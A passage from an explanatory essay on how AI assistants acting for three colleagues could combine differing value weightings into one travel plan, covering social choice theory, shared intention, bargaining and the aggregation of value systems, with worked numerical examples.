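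## Does joint planning need a group preference over world states?

The view that a group has to settle its preferences before it can plan together contains three separate claims:

- The group has to choose a plan.
- Its choices have to be consistent with one another.
- It has to have a ranking of world states before it starts planning.

The dispute is over how consistent the group has to be, and whether that consistency requires a ranking. Nobody disputes that the group has to choose, since A, B and C will end up in one vehicle whether they add up their worths, bargain or toss a coin. But a choice is much less than a ranking. If the colleagues pick the train by coin toss, that doesn't settle what they should do if the trains stop, and another toss next month may come out differently.

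### Whether a group can have preferences

The economist James Buchanan objected to the idea of a group preference. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Buchanan's *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954) replied that a group isn't the kind of thing that should have a consistent ranking. Voting and markets, he wrote, rest on an individualism "which presumes no social utility". *Quotation of the Day* (2017), by the economics blogger DBx, quotes this line and adds that democracy exists to give each person a say, since there is no "will of the people" to discover.

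*Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a 1962 chapter by Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, develops the objection. Unless a group is some sort of organism, it is hard to see why its decisions should aim at any particular goal. They result from the members' separate choices, combined under rules the members have agreed on. Buchanan and Tullock see no reason to expect or want these results to be orderly. They allow that talk of group rationality may be useful when the members share goals and a way of settling conflicts between them, but A, B and C are still looking for a way to settle theirs.

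Part of this disagreement is about the word "preference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* points out that the word is partly a term of art in this field, and that Arrow's use of it doesn't assume that groups have desires. Someone who adds a fourth row to the table of worths can treat it as the result of a calculation, without believing that the three colleagues share a mind.

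A majority cycle can still harm the group if a majority can reopen the booking at any time. Each option loses a majority vote to one of the others, so the colleagues could switch from the train to the flight, then to the car, and then back to the train. All three votes would pass even if the fees for each switch left everyone 0.1 points worse off. The colleagues would end up with the train they started with, each 0.3 points worse off.

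The group needs some consistency to avoid paying fees for nothing. A group ranking would provide it, but so would a commitment, such as a rule that a booking stands unless the facts change.

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks consistency can even give a group a mind of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates his argument with three colleagues at a Chicago airport who will take the train into town only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks the train fails just one test, and it is a different test for each of them, so the train passes every test by two votes to one. If the group sticks to these votes, it takes the train, even though every member thinks it shouldn't. Pettit concludes that the group has reached a judgment of its own.

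One objection in the encyclopedia is that each member may be trying to keep the group's judgments consistent, which would explain the result without a group mind. Either way, the example should worry anyone who puts a planning group's consistency above all else, because the members get a plan that none of them wanted.

### Travelling together for different reasons

Friedrich Hayek illustrated the opposite worry by comparing people who want central planning but disagree about its ends to people who commit themselves to a journey without agreeing where to go (recounted in Suzumura 2001, *Introduction*). A, B and C have at least agreed on the destination. How much more do they have to agree on before they can plan?

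Not very much, according to the philosopher Michael Bratman. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, lists conditions that he thinks are enough for two people to share an intention to travel to Boston:

1. Each intends that they travel there together.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the trunk of a car.
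3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together, and that each responds to what the other does.
4. Each will keep the intention only as long as the other does.
5. Both can see that all this is so.

None of these conditions mentions a joint ranking, or even a shared reason for going. In a lecture, Bratman (2014) describes two people who paint a house together, one because of the awful colour and the other because of the mildew. In the encyclopedia's example, legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even though each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable.

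Bratman also stresses that plans are usually partial. Someone can decide to visit a sister in Boston and work out later how to get from the airport to her house. Even an incomplete plan rules out buying a ticket to Paris and gives the traveller reason not to keep reconsidering the visit without new information. A group can therefore start planning a trip long before it could rank every way the trip might end.

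However, these conditions define what it is to share a plan but don't determine which plan A, B and C should share. Their detailed plans don't fit together as long as A wants plane seats and C wants a car. Intending to make the plans fit gives the assistants a reason to bargain, but no way to decide when to stop.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks the account also leaves out the obligations people take on when they act together. On her view, they owe it to each other to do their part, and nobody can withdraw without the others' agreement. Bratman replies that such obligations are common but not essential, since a string quartet of Ayn Rand readers who all insist "no obligations" can still play together. Gilbert's stricter version would probably suit the assistants better, because if each agent's intention lasts only as long as the others' do, the plan can dissolve after C has paid for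 three tickets. But binding the agents to a plan doesn't require them to rank the alternatives either.

### Acting as if there were a group preference

Agents that bargain without a group ranking can still look as though they had one. Let A's and B's worths count once each, and let C's count *w* times. The totals are then:

train: 6.8 + 7.6 + 3.6*w* = 14.4 + 3.6*w*

car: 4.2 + 5.4 + 7.4*w* = 9.6 + 7.4*w*

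The car beats the train when 3.8*w* exceeds 4.8, so C's weight must be above about 1.26. If the colleagues haggle and settle on the car, an observer could describe them as maximising a sum in which C's weight is 1.3. The flight can also come first, but if B and C each have a weight of 1, A's weight would have to exceed 16, because A barely prefers the flight to the train.

Weights like these exist for every Pareto-efficient plan, as long as the group can mix plans by lottery. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a geometric proof. The proof treats each plan as a point whose coordinates are its value to each member. A lottery between two plans lies on the straight line between their points, so the possible results form a convex shape, one with no dents. A flat surface can touch such a shape at any efficient point without cutting into it, and the tilt of the surface gives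 the weights.

Without lotteries, the set of achievable values may not be convex. Suppose the railway runs a replacement coach alongside the trains, worth 4.4 to A, 6.4 to B and 5.2 to C. Every other vehicle is worse than the coach for somebody, so the coach is Pareto-efficient. But no set of weights ranks it first, because a coin toss between the train and the car is worth 5.5, 6.5 and 5.5, which is better for all three.

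Colleagues who refuse to decide by coin toss could still sensibly take the coach. It gives every agent at least 63% of its best result, while the car, the next best on that measure, gives A only 60%. So the claim that efficient groups behave as if they had weights depends on the groups' willingness to decide by coin toss.

Even when the weights exist, the agents need not have started from them. Nash's bargaining rule, for example, selects a plan without being given weights, and an observer could only work them out afterwards. When the colleagues must pick a single vehicle, the rule selects the train if failing to agree means missing the meeting, worth 0 to everyone, but the car if it means a video call, worth 3 to everyone. With A and B each weighted at 1, C's weight would have to be at most 1.26 for the train and at least 1.26 for the car, although nobody's values have changed.

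The weights are also suspiciously easy to find. With weights of 1 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.86 for C, all three original options tie at about 12.2. An observer using these weights could describe any of the three, or any lottery over them, as best for the group.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch's earlier paper on the same result, lists such ties among its limitations. The weights can give equal scores to a range of deals, including some that leave one party worse off than no deal would. The paper also points out that serving one party and ignoring the other is Pareto-efficient. A group's efficiency is therefore a very poor guide to whether its members would accept the plan.

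A better argument for common weights applies when the group has several decisions to make. Suppose changing the vehicle would move one point from A to C, and changing the hotel would give A two points but take one from C. Making both changes would give A one point and leave C's total unchanged. A group that weighs its members differently in different decisions tends to miss trades like this.

But the agents could find the same trade by bargaining over the vehicle and the hotel together, without agreeing on weights first. The case for agreeing on weights gets stronger as the number of decisions grows, because eventually there are too many to bargain over at once.

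### When the stakeholders expect different things

Fixed weights also require the stakeholders to agree about what is likely to happen. Critch and Russell show why with a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

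If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. Now suppose it gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. By their own lights, each can expect

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

No robot with fixed weights can match this. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, then giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and halving it scores 20. The robot therefore gives Alice the whole cake if *r* is above two thirds, gives it to Bob if *r* is below one third, and halves it in between, whatever its colour. At exactly one third, the robot could use the colour to break the tie between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob, but Alice could still expect no more than 20. At exactly two thirds, the tie is between halving the cake and giving it all to Alice, and Bob could expect no more than 20.

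An efficient robot therefore has to change the weights as it learns. Critch and Russell derive the rule for a policy, meaning a full set of instructions for what to do after any sequence of observations. In words, it runs as follows:

1. Give each stakeholder a starting weight.
2. After each observation, multiply each stakeholder's weight by the probability that this stakeholder's beliefs gave to the observation.
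3. Work out how much each stakeholder can expect from each possible action, using that stakeholder's own beliefs and assuming that the robot will follow the same rule later.
4. Take the action with the highest weighted sum.

The calculation runs backwards from the last step, since the value of acting now depends on what the robot will do next. If both weights start at 0.5, a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.45 and Bob's to 0.05. Alice now counts nine times as much as Bob, so she gets the cake. If Alice and Bob had held the same beliefs, the robot would have multiplied both weights by the same number and their ratio would never have changed, which is the special case of Harsanyi's fixed weights.

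The trip can work the same way. Suppose the assistants will book tomorrow, and none of the stakeholders cares whether it rains before then. B thinks the chance of rain is 80%, A thinks 50% and C thinks 20%. All three start with equal weights.

| | Weights (A, B, C) | Train | Car | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 | 10.2 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| No rain | 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

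The efficient policy is to take the train if it rains and the car if it doesn't. By their own forecasts, A expects 5.5, B expects 7.2 and C expects 6.6. The total is 19.3, compared with 18 for always taking the train.

The group prefers the train in one case and the car in the other, although the rain makes no difference to either journey. Its ranking changes while the starting weights and the rule for changing them stay fixed. This is a problem for anyone who wants the group to rank the world states before it plans.

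However, some of the extra value may be an illusion, because Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake. Whatever its colour, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while two halves would have been worth a total of 40. If the real chance of red is 50%, each can expect only 15. Economists disagree about whether a group should respect a unanimous preference that its members hold only because they expect opposite things. A group that cares more about results than forecasts could reasonably cut the cake in half.

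The rule also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob had seen the baker's order form, Alice should want to know what was on it, and *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* suggests that she might trade some of her weight for the information. The policy also works only if both parties, including the loser, remain willing to honour their contract after it has settled their bets, as Critch and Russell acknowledge.

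### Histories and fair chances

Many values depend partly on how a group reaches a world state, but the discussion so far has assumed that states are the right things to rank. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) expresses values in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "this is always true" or "this is eventually true". Its agents judge whole histories, meaning every state and action from start to finish.

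In their example, a childcare robot called Rob has two toys to share between Adam and Beth. The agents hold three values, in this order of importance:

1. Subsistence: each child ends up with at least one toy.
2. Property: nobody ever takes a toy from somebody else.
3. Equality: the children end up with the same number of toys.

Rob could give one toy to each child. Or he could give both to Adam, and Beth could then grab one. Each child ends up with one toy either way, so a ranking based only on who has which toy doesn't distinguish the two histories, even though only the first respects property.

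The agents compare plans on the most important values first, and turn to the next level only if the plans tie. Grandi and colleagues chose this over numerical weights so that many small considerations, such as politeness, could never together outweigh safety. The order of the values can change which plan is best. If Rob has only one toy, the best plan is to give it to one of the children, but if equality came first and subsistence last, the best plan would be to keep it.

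This model doesn't help agents with different values to agree, because all its agents share one set of values. It also assumes that they have full information and that the result of every action is certain.

Defenders of ranking states can reply that the state should include the relevant history. If the state records whether anybody has ever grabbed a toy, the two histories end in different states, and the number of states at most doubles. But a group that cared about every detail of how it got somewhere would need a separate state for every possible history, and there are far too many histories for that. Ranking states therefore works well if the group knows in advance which few facts about the past will matter.

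Peter Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) objects to Harsanyi's assumption that a group's preferences between gambles should follow expected utility theory. Suppose a government has one indivisible good and two people have an equal claim to it. The government can give the good to the first person or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. If having the good is worth 1 and going without is worth 0, the gift scores 1 + 0 and the coin toss scores 0.5 + 0.5, so a weighted sum with equal weights rates the two policies equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance.

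The trip has the same problem when C's weight is about 1.26. The train, the car and every lottery between them then have the same weighted sum, so the colleagues have no reason to toss a coin. Nash's rule favors a lottery, because the best lottery between the two has a higher product than either vehicle alone. A group that follows Nash's rule therefore doesn't treat gambles as Harsanyi's theorem requires, even though the theorem's weights can always describe its final choice.

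Harsanyi replied that a group should be at least as rational as its members, and so follow the same axioms. A more accommodating reply is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Paying for the train after losing a fair toss could count as a different outcome from paying because A and B overruled C. The group then has to keep a record of the toss, or C could lose and immediately ask for another on the same grounds.

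### How plans cope with surprises

A plan that goes wrong is a better test of whether the colleagues need a group ranking. If the trains stop running, agents with a ranking switch to the car at once, while agents that bargained for the train have to bargain again. But if missing the meeting is worth nothing to anyone, Nash's rule also selects the car, so the ranking only saves some messages.

The two approaches differ more sharply if the organisers announce a video link, worth 3 to everybody, after the colleagues have agreed on the train. The journeys haven't changed, so a group with a ranking would stay with the train. But if the agents bargained again, Nash's rule would now pick the car. C's assistant would have good reason to call for new talks, which the other two would have good reason to refuse.

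Or suppose one of the travellers breaks an ankle and can't manage stairs. A ranking built from speed, emissions and cost would still put the train first, even if the station had no lift. The agents would have to add a new value and decide how much it counts, which the ranking was supposed to have settled already. The injury would disrupt a partial plan less, because the agents had expected to fill in some of it later. A rule that nobody pays until all three have confirmed would still work.

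To compare these approaches, researchers could give teams of agents the same tasks, have some teams agree on a ranking and others only on a plan, and then interrupt them with all three kinds of surprise. They would need to count the messages each team took to recover and ask the stakeholders whether they would have accepted the new plan. Most tests of negotiating agents stop when the parties reach a deal, so they don't measure how well agents recover. If the teams with rankings recovered faster from cancelled trains and did no worse with broken ankles, that would be good evidence for settling the group preference first.

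## How should different value weightings be reconciled?

So far, group rankings have mostly come from adding up the agents' worths. Other rules are just as easy to defend, and some of them don't put A, B and C in the same vehicle.

### The highest total or the highest minimum

Summing the worths counts every point equally, whichever agent gets it. Maximin, a rule often traced to the philosopher John Rawls, selects the option with the highest worth for whichever agent does worst under it.

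| | A | B | C | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 3.0 |
| Train | 6.8 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 18.0 | 3.6 |
| Car | 4.2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 17.0 | 4.2 |

The train has the highest sum and the car has the highest minimum. Switching from the train to the car lowers A's score by 2.6 points and B's by 2.2, and raises C's by 3.8, so the sum falls by 1 point. Maximin uses only the lowest score for each option, which is C's 3.6 for the train and A's 4.2 for the car, so B's loss doesn't affect the result.

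The agents could also use an intermediate rule that counts everybody but gives more weight to gains for whoever has least. Multiplying the worths, as in Nash's rule, does this and still favours the train. Adding up 1 divided by each worth and choosing the plan with the smallest total also favours the train, but only by 0.556 to 0.558. Squaring the worths before dividing favours the car instead. So somebody who picks the train may still care about C's position.

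The sum compares one person's gains with another's losses, so it assumes that a point gained by C makes up for a point lost by A. Maximin instead compares how well off each person is, so it assumes that C on the train really is worse off than A in the car.

Suppose C's assistant adds 1 to all three of its worths. Every sum rises by 1, so the train still has the highest sum. But the lowest worth for the train is now 4.6, so maximin switches from the car to the train. If the assistant instead multiplies its original worths by 1.3, the car beats the train on the sum by 19.2 to 19.1, while the train beats the car under maximin by 4.7 to 4.2. Multiplying the worths therefore reverses the result under both rules, although C would still make the same choices.

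The figures in the table look comparable because all the agents use scores from 0 to 10 and weights that add up to 1, so no option can be worth more than 10 to anyone. This convention is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether C cares more about the trip than A does. Another convention gives each agent's worst option a 0 and best option a 1. The train then has the highest sum, 1.93, ahead of the car with 1.52 and the flight with 1.37. Maximin can't separate the options, because each is somebody's worst and so has a minimum of 0.

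The economist Amartya Sen extended social choice theory to include comparisons between people, and *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) suggests that researchers who aggregate values could build on this work. The theory makes clear what each aggregation rule has to assume, but three particular colleagues may still have to agree among themselves on whether that assumption holds for them.

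### Why the order of aggregation matters

Under the first view, the group can choose a different vehicle depending on whether we first combine the values within each agent or first combine the agents' preferences on each value.

Under maximin, each agent uses its own weighting to calculate what each option is worth, and the group chooses the option whose lowest worth is highest, which is the car. Another method takes the lowest score any agent gives an option on each value, then adds the scores for the three values with equal weight. Because A, B and C share one table of scores, the lowest score is always the one in the table. The totals are 18 for the train, 17 for the car and 15 for the flight, so the train wins. This method also protects the lowest-scoring agent, but it ignores the individual weightings, which are the only thing the agents disagree about.

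Applying the weights before taking the lowest figure doesn't help. The train's 8 for speed adds 4.8 to its worth for A and 1.6 to its worth for B and C, so the lowest figure is 1.6. For every value, the lowest figure comes from somebody who gives that value a weight of only 0.2. Adding up the lowest figures gives 3.6 for the train, 3.4 for the car and 3.0 for the flight. The group ends up protecting whoever cares least about each value, which is hard to justify.

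Even with plain averages, the method of averaging can change which option wins if the agents score the options differently. Suppose A and C raise the car's score for low emissions to 7 because three people will share it, while B keeps its score at 5. If each agent calculates what each option is worth to it and the group adds the results, the car's total rises to 17.8 and the train still wins with 18. If the group instead averages the scores and the weights separately first, the car's average score for emissions is 6.33 and every value's average weight is one third, so the car wins with 6.1 to the train's 6.0. The car wins because averaging separately ignores that B, who cares most about emissions, also gives the car the lowest score for them.

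Abia and colleagues give the example of two people who both rank security as their most important value, but one takes it to mean that citizens should own guns and the other strict gun control. Combining their rankings puts security first, but combining their interpretations may produce a definition of security that neither of them recognises. Abia and colleagues suggest combining only interpretations that are reasonably close, or splitting the value into two, such as public and private security.

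### Finding a consensus weighting

A group can also combine the weightings first and then apply the result to the options. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding the value system closest to everybody's own. The method combines people's interpretations of the values in one step and their preferences among the values in another, so the problem with the car's emissions could arise here too. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) extends the method and tests it on more data.

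For a set of weights, the distance to be made as small as possible is:

distance = (Σ influence × |agent's weight − group weight|^*p*)^(1/*p*)

The sum runs over all the agents and values. Influence is how much each agent counts, and *p* is a number from 1 upwards that sets how heavily the formula penalises large gaps. (It has nothing to do with the function *p* in the first view.)

The weights that A, B and C place on speed are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, respectively. If all three have equal influence, the group's weight on speed depends on *p* as follows.

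| *p* | Group weight on speed | How it relates to the three weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | The median |
| 2 | 0.33 | The mean |
| Grows without limit | 0.4 | Halfway between the extremes |

At *p* = 1, moving the group's weight from 0.2 to 0.3 would bring it 0.1 closer to A's but take it 0.1 further from both B's and C's, so the weight stays at 0.2. At *p* = 2, squaring makes A's large gap count for more and pulls the weight up to the mean. As *p* grows without limit, only the largest gap matters, so the weight approaches 0.4, which is no more than 0.2 away from anyone's.

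The weights on emissions and cost are the same three numbers in a different order, so for any *p* the group gives all three values the same weight, which is one third after rescaling the weights to add up to 1. The train scores 6.0, the car 5.7 and the flight 5.0, so the group chooses the train for every *p*.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 utilitarian and the other end of the range egalitarian. The egalitarian setting is egalitarian about the weighting, but the plan it picks can still be worth much less to one agent than to another. In the trip example, it gives equal weights, which are equally far from all three agents' own weights, so no agent has a special complaint about the weighting. These weights pick the train, and C does have a complaint about that, because the train is worth 3.6 to C and 7.6 to B. Maximin picks the car instead.

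The utilitarian label is awkward too. When agents share one table of scores, applying the average weighting gives the average of their worths, so *p* = 2 is the setting that matches the sum of worths. With *p* = 1, a minority's weights may have no effect on the result.

Abia and colleagues propose comparing the decisions that value systems lead to, not the value systems themselves. Under their principle, minimal decision divergence, the group adopts the value system whose recommendations differ least from those of the members' own value systems. They leave open how to measure this difference. Discordance, the share of pairs of options ranked differently, produces a tie on the trip because it is the same between any two of the agents. Measuring how much worth each agent loses compared with its favourite option gives a clearer answer. The largest loss is 4.6 for the flight, 3.8 for the train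 and 2.8 for the car, so a group that wants to keep the largest loss small would take the car. This measure brings back the problem of comparing one agent's points with another's, but it reflects a loss the travellers would notice.

### What the method found in survey data

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey. They measured each country's preference for religiosity over "permissiveness" by the share of people who said religion was important in their lives. They acknowledge that this measure is crude, and they meant the exercise only as an illustration. In the extended version, they report the following results, where a figure above 0.5 means that the consensus favours religiosity.

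| *p* | Equal influence | Influence by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Grows without limit | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With equal influence, religiosity always comes first. When countries are weighted by population, permissiveness comes first at *p* = 1 and *p* = 2, because large countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain prefer it, but religiosity comes first at *p* = 3. In the last row, influence has no effect, and the result depends only on Georgia, where the share was 94%, and Czechia, where it was 22%. The consensus of 58% is halfway between them, and it would stay the same if the shares in the other 32 countries changed within that range.

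Lera-Leri and colleagues also used data from 795 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the Netherlands, who had each divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. For *p* from 2 to 10, the consensus ranked cost-effectiveness first and nature and landscape second, with leadership, cooperation and self-determination tied for third. At *p* = 1, cost-effectiveness tied with nature and landscape for first. As *p* grew without limit, all five values tied.

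The method was even less informative about how the values applied to the policies. Each resident judged each value either relevant or not relevant to each policy, and no value was judged relevant to any policy by a majority. The closest was leadership, which 45% of residents considered relevant to having the municipality take charge. At *p* = 1, the consensus was therefore that no value was relevant to any policy. At the other extreme, every value was exactly half relevant to every policy, because at least one resident had considered it relevant and at least one had not. Neither result would help anybody choose an energy policy, so a group that uses this method should probably avoid both ends of the range.

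To help choose *p*, Lera-Leri and colleagues calculate the value at which the consensus is equally far from both extremes. It was about 3 for the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 for the European data. This calculation describes the range but doesn't determine which part of it is fair.

### Several agreements instead of one

If a consensus represents nobody very well, a group could stop looking for one. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, let agents sort themselves into groups, each with its own agreed value system:

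1. Each agent starts from its own scores and weights, and has a limit on how far it will concede.
2. It links up with agents that are within both sides' limits.
3. It moves towards the agents it is linked to, while its own starting position pulls it back. The pull is stronger on values that matter more to it.
4. It drops links that have become too long and looks for new ones, until each linked group settles on one value system.

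No central agent has to collect everyone's values. But in the experiments, every agent could contact every other agent, which would be harder to arrange in a large network.

The researchers tested the method on 876 participants in the same Dutch consultation. With the tightest limits, the participants fell into 45 groups, one of them large and many containing a single person. Looser limits gave 8 groups, then 3, then 1. The 8 groups wanted quite different things. For example, becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands was one group's top choice and another's last. European countries formed 11 groups, then 2, then 1 as the limits loosened. The two groups were mostly western and eastern Europe, with Italy and Portugal in the eastern group.

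Participants' value systems were closer to their group's agreement than to the single consensus that Lera-Leri and colleagues' method produced. This is expected because smaller groups have less to disagree about, and groups of one would fit perfectly without any agreement. Nobody had asked the participants how far they would concede, so the limits on concessions were based on the spread of the data. The experiment therefore shows how groups form at a given level of flexibility, but doesn't measure how flexible people are.

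On the trip, the straight-line distance between any two of the three weightings is 0.57. If all the limits are above that, the colleagues form one group with equal weights and take the train. If C's limit is lower, A and B form a group without C. The formula then gives speed and emissions 0.47 each and cost only 0.07, although A and B both give cost 0.2. This happens because A and B each concede little on the value they care most about, and since the weights have to add up to 1, the weight on cost falls. This seems like a fault in the formula, because both members would have preferred a higher weight on cost.

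Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also look for groups, but learn them from people's choices between courses of action. They designed their algorithm to match each agent's preferences closely while keeping the groups distinct. They tested it in a simulation of a car that balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort, using 28 agents with 14 different value systems. The algorithm sorted the agents into four to six groups and still matched about 91% of their preferences.

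It sometimes found two groups whose different preferences led to the same behaviour. The researchers list this as a limitation, but it makes joint planning easier because groups that want the same plan don't need to reconcile their weightings to carry it out.

### From several groups to one plan

When the groups do want different plans, somebody still has to choose between them. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the Dutch government could propose different policies in different parts of the municipality. That could work for local energy but not for a shared trip.

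Suppose A and B form a group and average their weightings. The train is then worth 7.2 to the pair, the flight 5.0 and the car 4.8. C remains alone, so its values are still 3.6 for the train, 5.0 for the flight and 7.4 for the car. The colleagues could combine the two groups in at least three ways.

| Rule | Flight | Train | Car | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the groups, counting each member | 15.0 | 18.0 | 17.0 | Train |
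| Add the groups, counting each group once | 10.0 | 10.8 | 12.2 | Car |
| Choose the highest minimum for a group | 5.0 | 3.6 | 4.8 | Flight |

Counting each member gives the same totals as before, so grouping only saves some arithmetic. Counting each group once gives C twice as much influence as A or B. That would give C a reason to set a low limit and refuse to join anybody, since the colleague least willing to compromise gets the car. A or B could respond by refusing as well, which would leave all three separate again.

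The flight is the most surprising winner, because it has the lowest sum and the lowest individual worth. It wins because A's 7.0 and B's 3.0 average to 5.0, which hides B's bad result. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention as an alternative to giving every group its own behaviour, trains a single model for several groups by prioritising the worst-off group. The trip shows how this approach could overlook a badly-off person if the members of a group are too different from each other. A planner that uses groups in this way should also check the worst-off person in each one.

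### Learning a weighting from choices

All these rules require weights as input. Few people could say offhand that they give speed a weight of 0.6, so researchers usually infer the weights from people's choices.

The Dutch study used a method by Siebert and colleagues. A value's importance score is the total number of points a resident gives to the policies they consider that value relevant to. For example, if a resident gives 30, 40, 10 and 20 points to the first four policies, a value relevant to all four scores 100, while a value relevant only to the first two scores 70. If two values tie, the one the resident mentions in their written explanation goes first. The method is easy to follow, but it gives higher scores to values that apply to many policies, whether or not the resident cares about them more.

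Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer weights from behaviour, using inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, works out how an agent with those weights would behave, and adjusts the guess until the predicted behaviour matches the real behaviour. For simulated firefighters, it recovered the weights almost exactly, and the results predicted more than 99% of the agents' preferences between random courses of action. This test was easier than a real assistant's task, because the researchers gave the algorithm the simulated agents' complete decision rules, while a real assistant would see only a sample of what its stakeholder does.

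The algorithm had more trouble with drivers on a simulated road network based on Shanghai's. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The algorithm estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. These weights still predicted the driver's routes perfectly, because fast roads also tended to use less fuel. The choice of route therefore couldn't show whether the driver cared about efficiency or sustainability.

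This mistake is harmless when an assistant only has to choose routes for that driver, but it can matter a great deal once a group combines the weights. Suppose A's assistant has seen only that A prefers the flight to the train and the train to the car. It infers weights of 0.5 for speed, 0.15 for emissions and 0.35 for cost. The worths are then 6.75 for the flight, 5.5 for the train and 5.25 for the car, which is the right order. But the group's totals are now 18.05 for the car and 16.7 for the train, so A ends up with the car, A's last choice, even though the assistant explained all of A's choices correctly.

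Asking how strongly A prefers one option to another would narrow the possibilities, as would offering A choices in which the values conflict, such as a fast, cheap train that pollutes a lot. But more data about A wouldn't show how A's points compare with C's, because A would give the same answers if all of A's worths were twice as large. As Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note, many different functions can represent the same preferences, and their method needs to find only one of them.

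### Who decides how much each stakeholder counts?

Influence deserves as much attention as the choice of rule, because the same influences can have completely different effects in two groups that use different values of *p*. At *p* = 2, C's influence only has to be more than about 1.26 times A's or B's for the group to take the car, just as in the sum of worths. At *p* = 1, extra influence makes no difference until C counts for more than A and B together, at which point the group adopts C's weighting. As *p* grows without limit, the group would still take the train even if C counted a thousand times as much as the others.

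In Lera-Leri and colleagues' method, the decision-maker sets both the influences and *p*. Abia and colleagues point out that this gives the decision-maker a lot of discretion. They suggest a high *p* to protect minorities, for example when a city decides whether to replace stairs with ramps. They also say *p* = 1 can suit a decision-maker who wants to under-represent outliers, such as a small faction trying to undermine the process. An official who dislikes a minority could justify *p* = 1 by describing that minority as such a faction.

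Perhaps people who don't take part should count too. Abia and colleagues report that about 6.5% of Parisians took part in the city's 2023 participatory budget, although it was one of the more successful schemes. They recommend correcting for low participation by using a value system for the whole population. On the trip, no assistant acts for the people who live beside the motorway or under the flight path, except to the extent that B cares about emissions.

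Equal influence is the obvious starting point for three colleagues, but C could argue for more because C is paying. If they discuss influence after seeing the table, they are in effect discussing which vehicle to take, as they were when they chose among the vetoes. They would do better to agree on how much influence each person has before they know the options, and preferably for many trips at once, because then nobody can easily tell whom the agreement will favour.

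Lera-Leri and colleagues hope to let each member choose their own *p* in future. The group would then need a rule for combining those choices, and somebody would have to choose that rule too. A simpler precaution is to run the calculation with several rules and see where the results differ. With equal influence and individual worths, the sum, the product and maximin all rank the flight last, so the group can at least rule out the flight without choosing among those three rules.

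## What happens when the group preference does not stay fixed?

A joint plan takes several steps, and the group preference can shift between the first and the last, even if everybody accepts the rule for combining their preferences. This can happen without anyone changing their mind if the members' rankings form a cycle, if somebody joins or leaves, or if some members are more patient than others. It can also happen because a stakeholder's priorities change.

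### When majorities go in circles

For the trip, the flight beats the train by two votes to one, the train beats the car, and the car beats the flight. The assistants could vote on two options first and then vote between the winner and the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train or car | Train | Train or flight | Flight |
| Flight or car | Car | Car or train | Train |
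| Flight or train | Flight | Flight or car | Car |

If the agents don't look ahead, the option that enters last wins, so whoever writes the agenda can choose the vehicle. But in the third row, an agent A that looks ahead can see that the flight would lose to the car, so A should vote for the train in the first round. The train then beats the car, and A gets 6.8 instead of 4.2. If all three agents look ahead, the option that enters last never wins. Whoever writes the agenda can still choose the vehicle, but has to use a different order.

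If a majority can reopen the booking at any time, no vote is final. As we saw, a fee of 0.1 points per switch doesn't stop the colleagues from switching three times and ending up with their original booking, by which point each has lost 0.3 points. They can then repeat the cycle, because past fees don't affect the next vote. After twelve cycles, C would have lost 3.6 points, which is all that the train is worth to it.

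Raising the fee to 0.25 would keep the group on the train, because A gains only 0.2 by switching from the train to the flight and would then vote against the switch. The group would still reach the train from either of the other options, because each supporter of the other two switches gains at least 2.2 points.

Replacing majority voting with some other way of combining rankings doesn't solve the general problem. Arrow's theorem covers every rule that turns the rankings of two or more members into a group ranking of three or more options. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

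1. Whatever rankings the members have, the group ranking is complete and consistent. If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
2. If every member prefers X to Y, so does the group.
3. The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how the members rank X and Y.
4. No member is a dictator.

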